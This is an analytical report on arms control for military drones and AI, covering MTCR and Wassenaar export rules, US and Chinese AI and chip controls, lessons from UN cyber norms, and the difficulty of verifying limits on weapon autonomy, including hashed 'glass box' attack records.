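Members of an export control regime agree on a shared list of goods, software and technical knowledge, and each writes the list into its own law. When a company wants to export a listed item, officials in its own country grant or refuse the licence. Members tell each other about refusals, so that a buyer whom Germany has turned down can't quietly place the same order in Italy. Under the "no-undercut" policy of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a partner must consult the others before it considers selling an item that one of them has refused to export.

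None of the export control regimes has inspectors, a court or penalties. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, the regimes are not treaties, and members take every decision by consensus. Members are more likely to write a decision into national law if they all agreed to it, but any one of them can block it. Consensus also makes it hard to remove a member. Russia chaired the MTCR when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and remained chair until that October, according to NTI's chronology.

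### 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

The United States and six other countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 partners. Its strictest rules apply to Category I, which includes rockets and uncrewed aircraft able to carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. These thresholds were based on the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, about 500 kg, and the distance it would have to travel in the most compact theatre of war, roughly 300 km. Partners should treat Category I exports with "a strong presumption to deny" and approve them only on "rare occasions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). The only absolute ban is on exporting factories that make Category I systems.

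Large drones fell under these rules because the regime exempts crewed aircraft but not uncrewed ones. The American MQ-9 Reaper has a range of 1,850 km (DroneXL, 2025) and carries well over a tonne. An F-16 fighter can carry more, including a nuclear bomb, but is exempt.

Neither number measures autonomy, so a drone that a person steers and a drone that selects its own targets are treated the same if they are the same size. The uncrewed boats in the strait aren't covered because they don't fly.

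Suppose a company makes two versions of a propeller drone that flies 1,800 km at 400 km/h, one carrying 520 kg and the other 480 kg. Under the original guidelines, the heavier version is in Category I, so a licensing official starts by presuming the export should be refused. The lighter version is in Category II, which gives the official more freedom to decide based on the buyer and the purpose.

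The company can't move its drone into Category II just by advertising a smaller payload, because officials also consider whether an operator could trade range for payload. If the operator of the lighter drone could replace 40 kg of fuel with weapons and still fly 300 km, the drone counts as Category I. The company would have to build it so that it cannot carry the extra weight. Israel Aerospace Industries sells an export version of its Heron TP with a payload of 450 kg, and the advertised payload of China's Wing Loong II is 480 kg. A Hellfire missile weighs about 50 kg, so staying under the payload limit hardly reduces the damage a drone can do to a vehicle or a house.

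### Two American reinterpretations

From 2017 the United States asked its partners to loosen the guidelines for some drones, but never got consensus. In July 2020 the Trump administration unilaterally began treating large drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II. Under this change, both versions of the example drone would have received case-by-case review. Christopher Ford, the State Department official in charge, argued in New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports Under the MTCR* that the 1980s benchmark had not held up well. In *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, Kimball (2020) points to years of lobbying by American manufacturers. Both explanations are probably right.

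The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy and added more flexibility in its last weeks (Wilson and Swope, 2025, *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*). In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it does fighter jet exports. An anonymous official said the change would put the United States at the top of the drone market, ahead of Turkey and China (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). The change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy the more than 100 MQ-9s it had requested. Reuters (2025) also lists the United Arab Emirates and countries in eastern Europe as likely customers.

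Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could make it easier to relax them later for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads. Any partner can now follow the American example and reinterpret a guideline it dislikes. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* instead calls for more radical reform, on the grounds that the targeted spread of American missiles and drones is part of the solution. The change may do little damage to the regime's original purpose, since RAND studies from 2014 and 2018 played down the danger that buyers would turn large drones into cruise missiles. But it will probably lead more buyers to acquire armed drones.

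### What other countries sold

*How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* (Dent and Rumley, 2025) argues that the United States restricted its own drone exports for years, and the sales figures mostly support this. SIPRI's data show that China delivered 282 combat drones in the decade to early 2023, while the United States delivered 12. A single Saudi order for 100 Reapers would be about eight times that American total.

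| Exporter | Relation to the MTCR | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Partner | 12 combat drones in the decade to early 2023, all to Britain and France |
| China | Promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines | 282 combat drones to 17 countries in the same decade |
| Turkey | Partner since 1997 | Bayraktar TB2 to more than 30 countries; its maker, Baykar, reported exports of $1.8 billion in 2024 |
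| Israel | Says it follows the guidelines | About 60 per cent of all drones exported from 1985 to 2014, mostly for surveillance |

China's customers for armed drones include Algeria, Egypt, Indonesia, Iraq, Jordan, Kazakhstan and Myanmar, according to a SIPRI list in FlightGlobal.

American officials read the MTCR's "strong presumption to deny" strictly for many years, and other governments evidently did not. The usual explanation, that the regime held back the United States while its competitors were free, overlooks the commitments China and Turkey had made. Army Recognition, a trade publication, writes that China faces none of the MTCR's limits, but China made a promise in 1992. Turkey is a full partner in the regime. Its TB2 sold widely partly because it carries only about 150 kg, far below the Category I line, but Turkey also exports the much larger Akıncı, which carries over a tonne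 and which Saudi Arabia ordered in 2023.

### Wassenaar and the Russian veto

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, has 42 members and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its lists include military drones, as well as civilian drones that can fly out of their operator's sight for at least an hour, or at least 30 minutes if they can also handle strong gusts. The lists also cover fast computers, some chips, chipmaking equipment and certain hacking tools, all of which are relevant to AI. In 2025 they had no entry for AI models themselves.

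Russia is a member and China is not. Other members say that Russia has repeatedly blocked new entries to the control list since 2022. Western governments need Russia's consent to add electronics to that list, even though they are trying to keep advanced electronics away from the Russian armed forces.

They have responded by leaving Russia out. A group of like-minded governments agrees on the technical wording, and each then puts it into national law. In September 2024 the United States did this for quantum computers and some advanced chip-making equipment, and offered licence-free trade in these items to countries with matching controls. The European Union followed in 2025 with a common list that included items Russia had kept off the Wassenaar list. This is faster than waiting for consensus, but Wassenaar members outside the group have not agreed to control the new items, so their companies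 may keep selling them.

### American chips

US export controls on AI chips also cover chips that foreign factories make with US technology, including those that TSMC makes in Taiwan for Nvidia.

The United States has often changed its export rules for advanced chips and AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced worldwide licensing for advanced chips and, for the first time, for the weights of closed AI models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. That May, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new requirements. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses dual-use exports, loosened the rules for China. Its *Revision to License Review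 Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review.

The rules later became tighter in other places. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, guidance of May 2026 reminded exporters that a company with its headquarters in China needs a licence wherever it receives the chips. A Chinese company that could not buy a processor could still rent time on one in a foreign data centre, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

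A rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must check whether owners in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, control their customers. The rule also requires licences for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the commerce secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will pass chips on. Enforcement resembles policing money laundering, because an honest exporter may see only a Singaporean company with a plausible business plan.

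All these rules concern the large chips that companies use to train and run big models, but a weapon can work with much less computing power. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a Russian attack drone able to pick its own targets ran on an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer that hobbyists and robot makers buy.

### Chinese drone parts

China makes most of the world's small drones and many of the parts used in drones made elsewhere. In September 2023 it began requiring export licences for some drone engines, infrared cameras, radars, lasers and radio links. A year later it dropped a temporary control on certain consumer drones, but banned the export of any civilian drone that the seller knows is for military use.

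In October 2024, China sanctioned the American manufacturer Skydio after it sold drones to Taiwan. Skydio's battery supplier stopped deliveries, and the company had to ration batteries to one per drone for months. China's export controls have been less effective in Ukraine, where both sides continued to obtain Chinese parts. The controls also encouraged manufacturers to find replacements. In March 2025, the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered 1,000 attack drones that it said contained no Chinese components.

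### China's draft list

China has begun to control AI technology too. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The AI entries cover large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing. Some have clear military uses. According to Xinhua, the draft would ban the export of AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and restrict the export of AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover core technology for agents that serve national defence.

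The ministry considers technology exported when it moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would therefore count as an export, but letting the customer use it through a website, app or programming interface would not. This distinction probably matters more to armies than to shops, because an army does not want to send its secrets to a server in China. It would want its own copy, which the Chinese company would need a licence to supply.

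Most AI technology could still be exported freely under the controls Beijing is seeking, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Companies that release technology openly would get licences almost automatically, and the controls would not cover anything already public.

Public comment closed on 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, the commerce ministry's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires exporters to register each transfer and state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. The AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases by 22 October, according to a state-linked account quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). If these cases are typical, registration gives Beijing a record of transfers but stops few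 of them.

### What the lists miss

Ukrainian and Russian workshops build small attack drones from motors, cameras and radios that hobbyists use for racing. Such a drone may fly for only 15 or 20 minutes, which puts it below even Wassenaar's limits. Governments could lower the limits, but they would then have to license toys and crop sprayers, and officials would receive far more applications than they could review. Governments can also restrict sales by purpose, as China does with its ban on military use, but a shop in Shenzhen that sells 200 motors rarely knows what the buyer will use them for.

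Freely downloadable AI models are even harder to control. Wassenaar and the MTCR exempt software in the public domain, the American rule of January 2025 exempted published weights, and China's draft has a similar exemption. A practical reason for these exemptions is that a licence requirement cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

A navy could take a free image-recognition model and train it further on its own photographs of a rival's frigates. It would still need good photographs and sea trials to make the model reliable, but it can take the photographs and run the trials itself, so it needs no export licence that a foreign government could refuse.

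### Delay, or a different supplier?

American drones first fired missiles in combat in 2001. Ten years later, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones, according to a count Horowitz published with two colleagues. Then China started selling them. Between 2011 and 2019, 18 countries obtained armed drones, and 11 of those countries got them from China. Restraint seems to have worked while the few governments that could make armed drones all practised it. But some of the delay had other causes. Early armed drones depended on satellite links that few countries had, and many governments would have waited for the technology to mature anyway.

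Buyers that switched to Chinese drones sometimes got a worse product. After the United States refused to sell it Predators, Jordan bought Chinese CH-4s and by 2019 was trying to sell them. That year, a US inspector general reported that only one of Iraq's CH-4s was fully fit for missions. Controls that push buyers towards worse drones may suit a government that wants to keep a rival weak, but are less attractive to one worried about accidents. It is hard to know how many of China's 282 sales American controls caused, because Chinese drones were much cheaper and some customers would have chosen them anyway.

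Controls on a single part can fail quickly. In October 2020 Canada suspended exports of the camera and targeting unit used on the TB2 drone, after Azerbaijan flew the drone against Armenian forces. Baykar, the drone's maker, replaced the part with a Turkish one and later sold the TB2 to many more countries.

Advanced chips are harder to replace, since only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. According to the Reuters report in AsiaOne, American chip controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding workarounds and narrowing the gap. This is better evidence of delay than any from drones, but the American companies also had more money and an earlier start. The controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, so some of the delay may be lost in later years.

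A government that refuses a sale also loses influence over how the buyer uses the weapon. The Congressional Research Service notes that American officials check on exported drones, that buyers may not pass them on without permission, and that buyers of Category I drones must consult the United States periodically about their use. Washington could add conditions on testing and operator training, which would give some of the Political Declaration's promises more force. But it would have to be willing to withhold spare parts from buyers that broke these conditions, and because it competes with Turkey and China for sales, it has good reason to overlook violations.

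## What does the record of cyber norms suggest?

Export controls can do little about software that anyone can download. States faced the same problem with cyber operations, which use software to spy on, disrupt or damage other people's computers. No treaty limits such operations between governments. Instead, states have spent more than 25 years at the United Nations working out voluntary norms and ways to contact each other. UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026) looks in this work for lessons that might help future talks on military AI.

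### Eleven norms and a breakdown

Russia first raised the subject of cyber norms in 1998. For years, small groups of government experts did most of the work in closed meetings, and they could issue a report only if every member agreed.

| Years | Forum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | Expert group | No report |
| 2009–2015 | Three expert groups in turn | Reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015 |
| 2016–2017 | Expert group | No report |
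| 2019–2021 | Expert group and open-ended working group, side by side | A report from each in 2021 |
| 2021–2025 | Second open-ended working group | Contact directory, eight confidence-building measures, plan for a permanent body |
| From 2026 | Global Mechanism | Yearly meetings, with a review conference every fifth year |

The 2013 group agreed that international law applies in cyberspace. The 2015 group, whose 20 members included American, Chinese and Russian experts, added eleven voluntary norms. Most concern cooperation, such as reporting software flaws or helping a country under attack. A few concern restraint, such as not damaging infrastructure that serves the public and not harming another country's computer emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with attacks. In December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to use the 2015 group's report as a guide.

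The next group failed to agree on a report in June 2017. The United States wanted the report to spell out how self-defence and the law of armed conflict apply to cyber operations. Cuba's expert objected that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations, and Russia and China reportedly resisted too. The experts had accepted the general principle four years earlier but disagreed over how to apply it, and governments have still not settled that question.

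In 2018 the General Assembly approved both an expert group, which the United States wanted, and a competing working group open to every member state, which Russia wanted. Both kept the eleven norms. A second such working group finished in July 2025 by agreeing on a single permanent body, the Global Mechanism. *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, published by the European think tank interface, credits this agreement with preventing another split.

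States have continued their old arguments in the new body. Its first session, in March 2026, ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would lead the working groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. States adopted the agenda in July. At that meeting, Russia pressed for binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an approving account by NAIIS, a Russian association. The European Union wanted to start by putting existing measures into practice. The two working groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on helping countries protect it, were due to hold their first meetings from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA.

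### Who answers the directory?

The UN's main practical achievement is a directory of diplomats and technical experts whom other governments can contact about a cyber incident. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) traces the idea to a mention of national contacts in the 2013 report. The directory launched almost 11 years later, in May 2024, when 92 states had named someone. UN officials test it by emailing the contacts and asking them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. They ran the first simulated incident in March 2025.

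Nobody seems to have published figures on how often governments use the directory in real incidents. Statements at the July 2026 meeting, in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, suggest that governments rarely use it. Argentina said that tests were not enough and that states needed the confidence to use the directory when necessary. Israel looked forward to turning it into a responsive tool for crises, which implies that it isn't one yet. Australia worried instead that too many requests could overwhelm small countries. Vanuatu said the same few officials often run all its channels, including a separate network for cybercrime.

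The OSCE, whose members exchange military data under the Vienna Document, started earlier. Its members, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States, adopted 11 voluntary cyber measures in 2013 and five more in 2016. Under these measures, states can exchange strategies, name contact points and consult each other about incidents that might cause tension. According to interface's *Cyber confidence building measures*, regional bodies have an advantage because they often bring together neighbours on bad terms. It is hard to find a public case in which OSCE consultations settled a serious cyber incident, although a successful consultation might well stay confidential.

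Only one use of a cyber channel is well known, and it suggests that a channel can deliver a warning without making the recipient heed it. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to send urgent cyber messages through their nuclear risk reduction centres. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this link to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. When the message arrived, Russian hackers had already stolen and leaked the Democrats' emails.

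### Theft for commercial gain

The clearest sign of restraint came from a deal outside the UN. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to give its companies an advantage. The deal did not prohibit ordinary spying. The two governments also set up a hotline and twice-yearly meetings of senior officials to review complaints.

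China had strong reasons to agree. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in 2014. Shortly before the summit, the American press reported that the US government was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies.

In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that breaches by groups based in China had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. Few norms have such a good measure of compliance. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding. Xi was then fighting corruption and reorganising the armed forces, which may have stopped officers who hacked companies for private profit. Some of the remaining hackers also chose targets that gave them wider access. One Chinese group broke into firms that manage other companies' computers, so a single breach could let it reach many clients.

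The restraint did not last. By November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. The following month the United States and several allies publicly accused hackers working with China's Ministry of State Security of commercial theft, which China denied. The review meetings had lapsed by then and a trade war had begun, but it is unclear which contributed more to the breakdown. The agreement probably reinforced a decline in hacking that was already under way and helped sustain it for a year or two. That was a decent result for a non-binding promise, but the promise was narrow and China faced a credible threat if it refused.

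### Ukraine's power grid

The first big test of the norm on critical infrastructure came in December 2015, five months after Russia's expert agreed to the text. Hackers took over the computers of three Ukrainian electricity companies and switched off power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. A year later, another attack cut power in part of Kyiv for about an hour. The United States and its allies blame Russian military intelligence for the attacks, but Russia denies responsibility.

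Russia denied responsibility for the December attacks that cut off people's electricity, rather than arguing that they were lawful. This at least avoided a public challenge to the norm. Russia's defenders could argue that the norm did not apply. It covers only acts "contrary to its obligations under international law", and many governments understand the 2015 norms as rules for peacetime, while Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict.

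The norm also covers only damaging infrastructure or impairing its operation, and does not explicitly mention breaking in and waiting. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, points to the apparently widespread practice of planting malware in rivals' power grids, transport controls and water systems. In 2024, for example, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. China denied this too. Meyer, who advises the Swiss organisation ICT4Peace, treats such malware as evidence that states often ignore the norms, though a government lawyer could reply that it had not yet caused any damage.

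### Naming the culprit

Governments can rarely arrest foreign state hackers, so they often punish them by accusing them publicly. These accusations can take years. The United States did not charge six Russian officers over the Ukrainian grid attacks until October 2020, almost five years after the first attack.

Preparation can speed up the response to a cyberattack. Tonga told the July 2026 meeting that its existing relationships with partners brought rapid help after an attack on its health system the previous year. Those relationships also led to a joint public attribution with Australia and New Zealand. Such support helps a small country a lot, because it may lack the technical evidence and diplomatic weight to accuse an attacker alone.

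The effect on attackers is much less certain. Chatham House's *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (2026) finds that Ukraine and its allies have won tactical successes against hackers who act for Russia without being officials, but have not strategically weakened them. Sanctions often have little effect because the hackers have few assets in the West, and Russia has shown that it will tolerate the damage to its reputation. The paper concludes that sanctions may be useful mainly as a signal that misconduct has political consequences, and leaves open whether signals alone deter anyone.

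### How far the comparison holds

Cyber operations and military AI both depend on software that a military can copy, alter and hide. Private companies build much of this software and often understand it better than officials do. Yet diplomats have kept companies at a distance in the cyber talks. Dominioni reports that China and the United States were among the states wary of giving private actors specific roles in confidence-building. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* reports that some governments were still objecting to outside organisations taking part in 2026. The REAIM summits have done better, since companies attend them.

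The comparison works better for some kinds of military AI than for others.

| | Cyber operation | Uncrewed boat | Targeting software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a rival see it in use? | Often only months later | Yes, by eye or radar | No, only the strike |
| What is usually unclear? | Who did it | Why the boat did it | Whether anyone checked the recommendation |
| Who has the best evidence? | The victim and security companies | The boat's owner, though the other ship has its own record | The military that uses the software |

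A frigate's captain will usually know, or soon learn, who owns a boat heading towards the ship, but publicly accusing the owner won't explain why it is approaching. The captain also has only minutes to respond, so a contact who must reply within 24 hours is no use during the encounter. The UN's directory of contacts would be a better model for the inquiry afterwards.

Secrecy matters less to many uses of military AI than to hacking. Spies need their malware to stay secret, so governments have little interest in rules that would expose it. A few states proposed in the UN talks that governments be more open about their cyber capabilities, but no others supported the idea. A navy that patrols with uncrewed boats expects others to see them, and sometimes wants them to, so it gives up less by accepting a rule about lights or distance.

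Targeting software is closer to the cyber case, but its use is harder to monitor. FireEye could count Chinese breaches because it worked inside the victims' networks. No outside company has the access to a foreign headquarters needed to count how many targets an officer approved without reading the file. Militaries also use this software mainly in war, when restraint puts them at the greatest disadvantage and the peacetime habits behind many cyber norms have the least influence.

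### Where to begin, and with whom

States had agreed on eleven norms by 2015 but had no worldwide list of people to contact about a breach until 2024, and working in that order probably slowed them down. Dominioni also found that tests and exercises attracted little support as separate proposals but much more once they became ways of making the list work. Negotiators on military AI could therefore start with a list of contacts for incidents, then add a standard message and a yearly exercise. The message may be difficult to agree on, since states still had no agreed standard message for cyber incidents when the second working group closed.

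Governments can start with small measures and still pursue better ones later. Kerstin Vignard, who led UNIDIR's support for the cyber talks, argued in CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021) that governments would wait years if they first insisted on being able to verify every agreement. She preferred that they take practical steps while researchers worked on verification.

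Unlike the Political Declaration, the cyber norms began in a small group of experts that included the main rivals, and other states were asked to accept them afterwards. This made it easier to hold China and Russia to the norms than to a text drafted only by like-minded states. But each expert had a veto, and the 2017 group ended without agreement. Global Partners Digital (2026) warned in April that the new Global Mechanism could stall for the same reason if states interpret consensus as unanimity. The Obama–Xi understanding avoided this problem because it needed the agreement of only the two governments in the dispute.

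Follow-up has been the weakest part of the cyber norms process. According to interface, the second working group could not agree on a checklist for carrying out the norms, even though its chair had drafted one. Meyer wants states to review each other's conduct, as they do on human rights at the UN. A similar review of military AI would depend on what each defence ministry chose to disclose.

A sceptic could fairly say that cyber norms have restrained states very little, despite the many texts agreed. Russia accepted the infrastructure norm and, by the Western account, broke it within the year. Malware has spread through the systems the norm was meant to protect. Supporters can answer that nobody can count the attacks governments decided against, and that victims now have an agreed standard to cite. Both points are true, but neither is evidence that a major power gave up an operation it wanted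 to carry out. The best candidate for such restraint is China's curbing of its commercial hacking, which owed much more to the threat of sanctions than to a UN norm.

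## Why are limits on autonomy hard to verify?

A government would have to look inside its rival's weapons to check whether they comply with a limit on autonomy, and even that might not be enough.

Suppose two governments agree that a person must choose every target their drones attack. Both own the same type of armed drone, which has two modes and a software setting that switches between them. In the first mode, the drone sends camera pictures to an operator, who picks a target and orders it to fire. In the second, which the agreement bans, the drone's computer picks a target from the same pictures and fires by itself.

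### Checking one drone

Satellite photographs would show the airfield and any drones parked outside, but a drone looks the same in both modes.

Counting weapons doesn't help either. It worked for missiles because every missile above the limit was a violation, whatever its owner meant to do with it. Under a limit on autonomy, forty drones that are all legal today could violate the agreement tomorrow without any change in their number.

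Inspectors could open a drone and examine its hardware. They would find a camera, which the operator needs in order to see, and a computer, which the drone needs in order to navigate. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that making such a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch. If the drone had no such switch, its owner could install new software. (Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want a ban.)

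Reading the code seems more promising, because that is where the modes differ, but inspectors would have to check that the program they read matches the one installed on each of the forty drones. If the software includes a neural network, much of what they read will be its weights. Researchers are trying to work out what these numbers do, but according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

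Even a perfect inspection could be out of date within an hour. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a state could update its software after the inspectors leave, which is much faster than building another missile.

The host could also demonstrate the drone, but would naturally do so in the first mode. Inspectors would learn that the drone can obey an operator, but not whether it can work without one.

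*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) concludes that it is "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously. It also quotes a US national commission on AI, which called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended looking for ways to verify it.

Outsiders might instead notice the development of autonomous weapons. Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that weapons good enough to matter in battle would need extensive trials in autonomous mode, which a state would struggle to hide. That argument is weaker now, because Russia has reportedly already used a fully autonomous drone in Ukraine, and a state that finishes its trials before joining an agreement has fewer left to hide.

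A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and mounts under the wings. Altmann thinks this would have been the best solution but that it is too late, since around 40 countries now own armed drones.

### Openness and secrets

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments don't allow more inspections because inspections reveal things that would help an enemy. With enough access, each side could make sure that the other was keeping its word, and both could avoid an expensive arms race. But an agreement has to allow enough openness to expose cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

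Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing UN inspectors. The security office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had already infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and inspections thorough enough to prove that the weapons were gone could also have shown the United States how to reach Saddam. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and this interpretation contributed to the invasion of 2003.

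Democracies have had similar fears. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces partly because inspectors would have seen how little war material it had in stock.

The theory comes down to two tests. The chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating, and the secrets a state gives away must cost it less than the agreement is worth. (This simplifies Coe and Vaynman's model, in which the second test is whether the inspecting side would still keep the agreement after learning the secrets.)

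The numbers in this example are invented to show how the tests work. Suppose a state would gain 20 points by cheating, values the agreement at 30 points, and would lose 50 if caught, counting both the lost agreement and the rival's retaliation. The chance of detection then has to be above 40 per cent, and the loss from revealing secrets has to be below 30 points.

| What the agreement limits, and how the other side checks | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Cost of secrets | Does the agreement work? |
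|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos: satellites | 90% | 45 | 0 | Yes |
| Targeting code: satellites | 5% | 2.5 | 0 | No, cheating pays |
| Targeting code: one announced inspection a year | 25% | 12.5 | 15 | No, cheating pays |
| Targeting code: frequent surprise inspections | 45% | 22.5 | 40 | No, the secrets cost too much |
| Targeting code: permanent monitoring of every drone | 90% | 45 | 70 | No, the secrets cost too much |

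Limits on missile silos are easy to verify because silos are large and slow to build, and a rival's satellites would photograph them with or without an agreement. An inspection of targeting code thorough enough to have a good chance of detecting a violation would reveal too many military secrets. An inspector who reads the code may learn what a drone mistakes for a tank, and therefore how to fool it.

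War makes the first test harder to pass. If autonomous mode could save a state from defeat, the gain from cheating might be 80 points instead of 20. Even certain detection would not deter the state, because the penalty for getting caught is only 50 points.

Governments could try to raise the penalty for violations, but other states would have to be willing to impose it. Most technical proposals are instead meant to make checks reveal fewer secrets. A commentary in War on the Rocks warns that progress on one side of the problem can make the other side harder. AI that is better at finding violations in inspection data, for example, will also be better at finding secrets in it.

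Coe and Vaynman's theory fits the cases they studied, but it assumes that both governments would want a limit if they could verify it. The theory therefore cannot show whether the United States, China or Russia would want a limit on autonomy.

### Warships, reactors and drones

Political scientists have also compared 24 weapon technologies to see how their civilian uses affect arms control. They asked how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they will see more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

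| Technology | Are military and civilian uses easy to tell apart? | How widespread is it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, from the 1970s | Yes | Few uses | Limits that satellites could check |
| Warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes | Many uses | Limits that spies and newspapers could check |
| Production of nuclear material | No | Few uses | Limits with intrusive inspections |
| Anti-satellite weapons, from the 1970s | No | Many uses | Three rounds of failed US-Soviet talks |
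| Drones, from 2006 | No | Many uses | No agreed limits |

The anti-satellite talks show how bad the last combination can be. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans replied that they would never use it as a weapon but struggled to prove this.

Military AI probably belongs in the same group. An inspector who studied a drone's targeting software might also learn about missiles and aircraft that use similar code, and about the company that sells a civilian version. But the comparison doesn't quite fit the forty drones, because all of them are plainly military and the difficulty is in telling two military modes apart.

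A technology can become easier to verify over time. In the early 1960s American analysts had trouble distinguishing the Soviet space programme from the missile programme, because both used the same rockets and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets looked different. A state could likewise give its remotely piloted drones a distinctive shape, but it could still install software that made them autonomous without changing that shape.

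Based on this comparison, the paper recommends regulating what states do with AI instead of what they own. The drawback is that other states discover a violation only after it has caused harm.

### Sealed records

Gubrud and Altmann's proposal accepts this drawback. Instead of certifying the drone in advance, an international body would check each attack afterwards.

Suppose an operator orders an attack at 14:03:07 and the drone fires two seconds later. The control station saves a file containing the video the operator saw, a film of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The military keeps this file and computes its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A device called a glass box, whose design is public, stores the hash and the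 time. A second glass box on the drone records the moment of firing and receives a copy of the hash over the radio link.

The international body collects the hashes, which reveal nothing about the fighting. Perhaps a year later, it asks for the files on a few attacks. It could choose the attacks at random or because something looked odd, such as a reaction too fast for a person or a swarm that split into more groups than its operators could have steered. It then computes each file's hash again, and if the new hash matches the old one, nobody has altered the file. The two times show whether the order came before the shot, and the copy on the drone shows that it was in contact with that control station.

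Such records would pass both tests in the example if they gave a 50 per cent chance of detection and revealed secrets worth only 10 points. But there are several ways to defeat them.

A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since the military sealed it, but not that the file was accurate to begin with. The computer might choose the target and prompt the operator to press a button. Video would help in that case, because investigators could see that the operator had looked at the screen for only two seconds. Video would also be useful evidence against an officer who approves 300 targets a day, but the scheme covers only uncrewed weapons, and crewed aircraft may carry out those strikes.

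A state could also keep undeclared drones that have no glass box. If an enemy's jamming stops the hash from reaching a declared drone, an attack that followed the rules will look like a violation, and a government that broke the rules can falsely blame jamming. Finally, the state could claim that the files burned in an air raid.

Drones that explode on their targets leave a particularly large gap in verification, because they destroy their own glass boxes. Altmann suggests that they send their data to the control station just before the attack, but he says the rules for such weapons still need work.

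Gubrud and Altmann's short article *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* argues that records, inspections and ordinary intelligence together would make cheating not worth the risk. This is plausible for a state that cares about its reputation and is fighting a limited conflict. But a government losing a war may not worry about an inquiry the following year.

The scheme was still a design when Altmann described it in April 2024. He expected it to add negligible cost, since armed forces already record remote attacks and hashing software is common. But he called for simulations and a systematic study of cheating, followed by hardware tests with governments.

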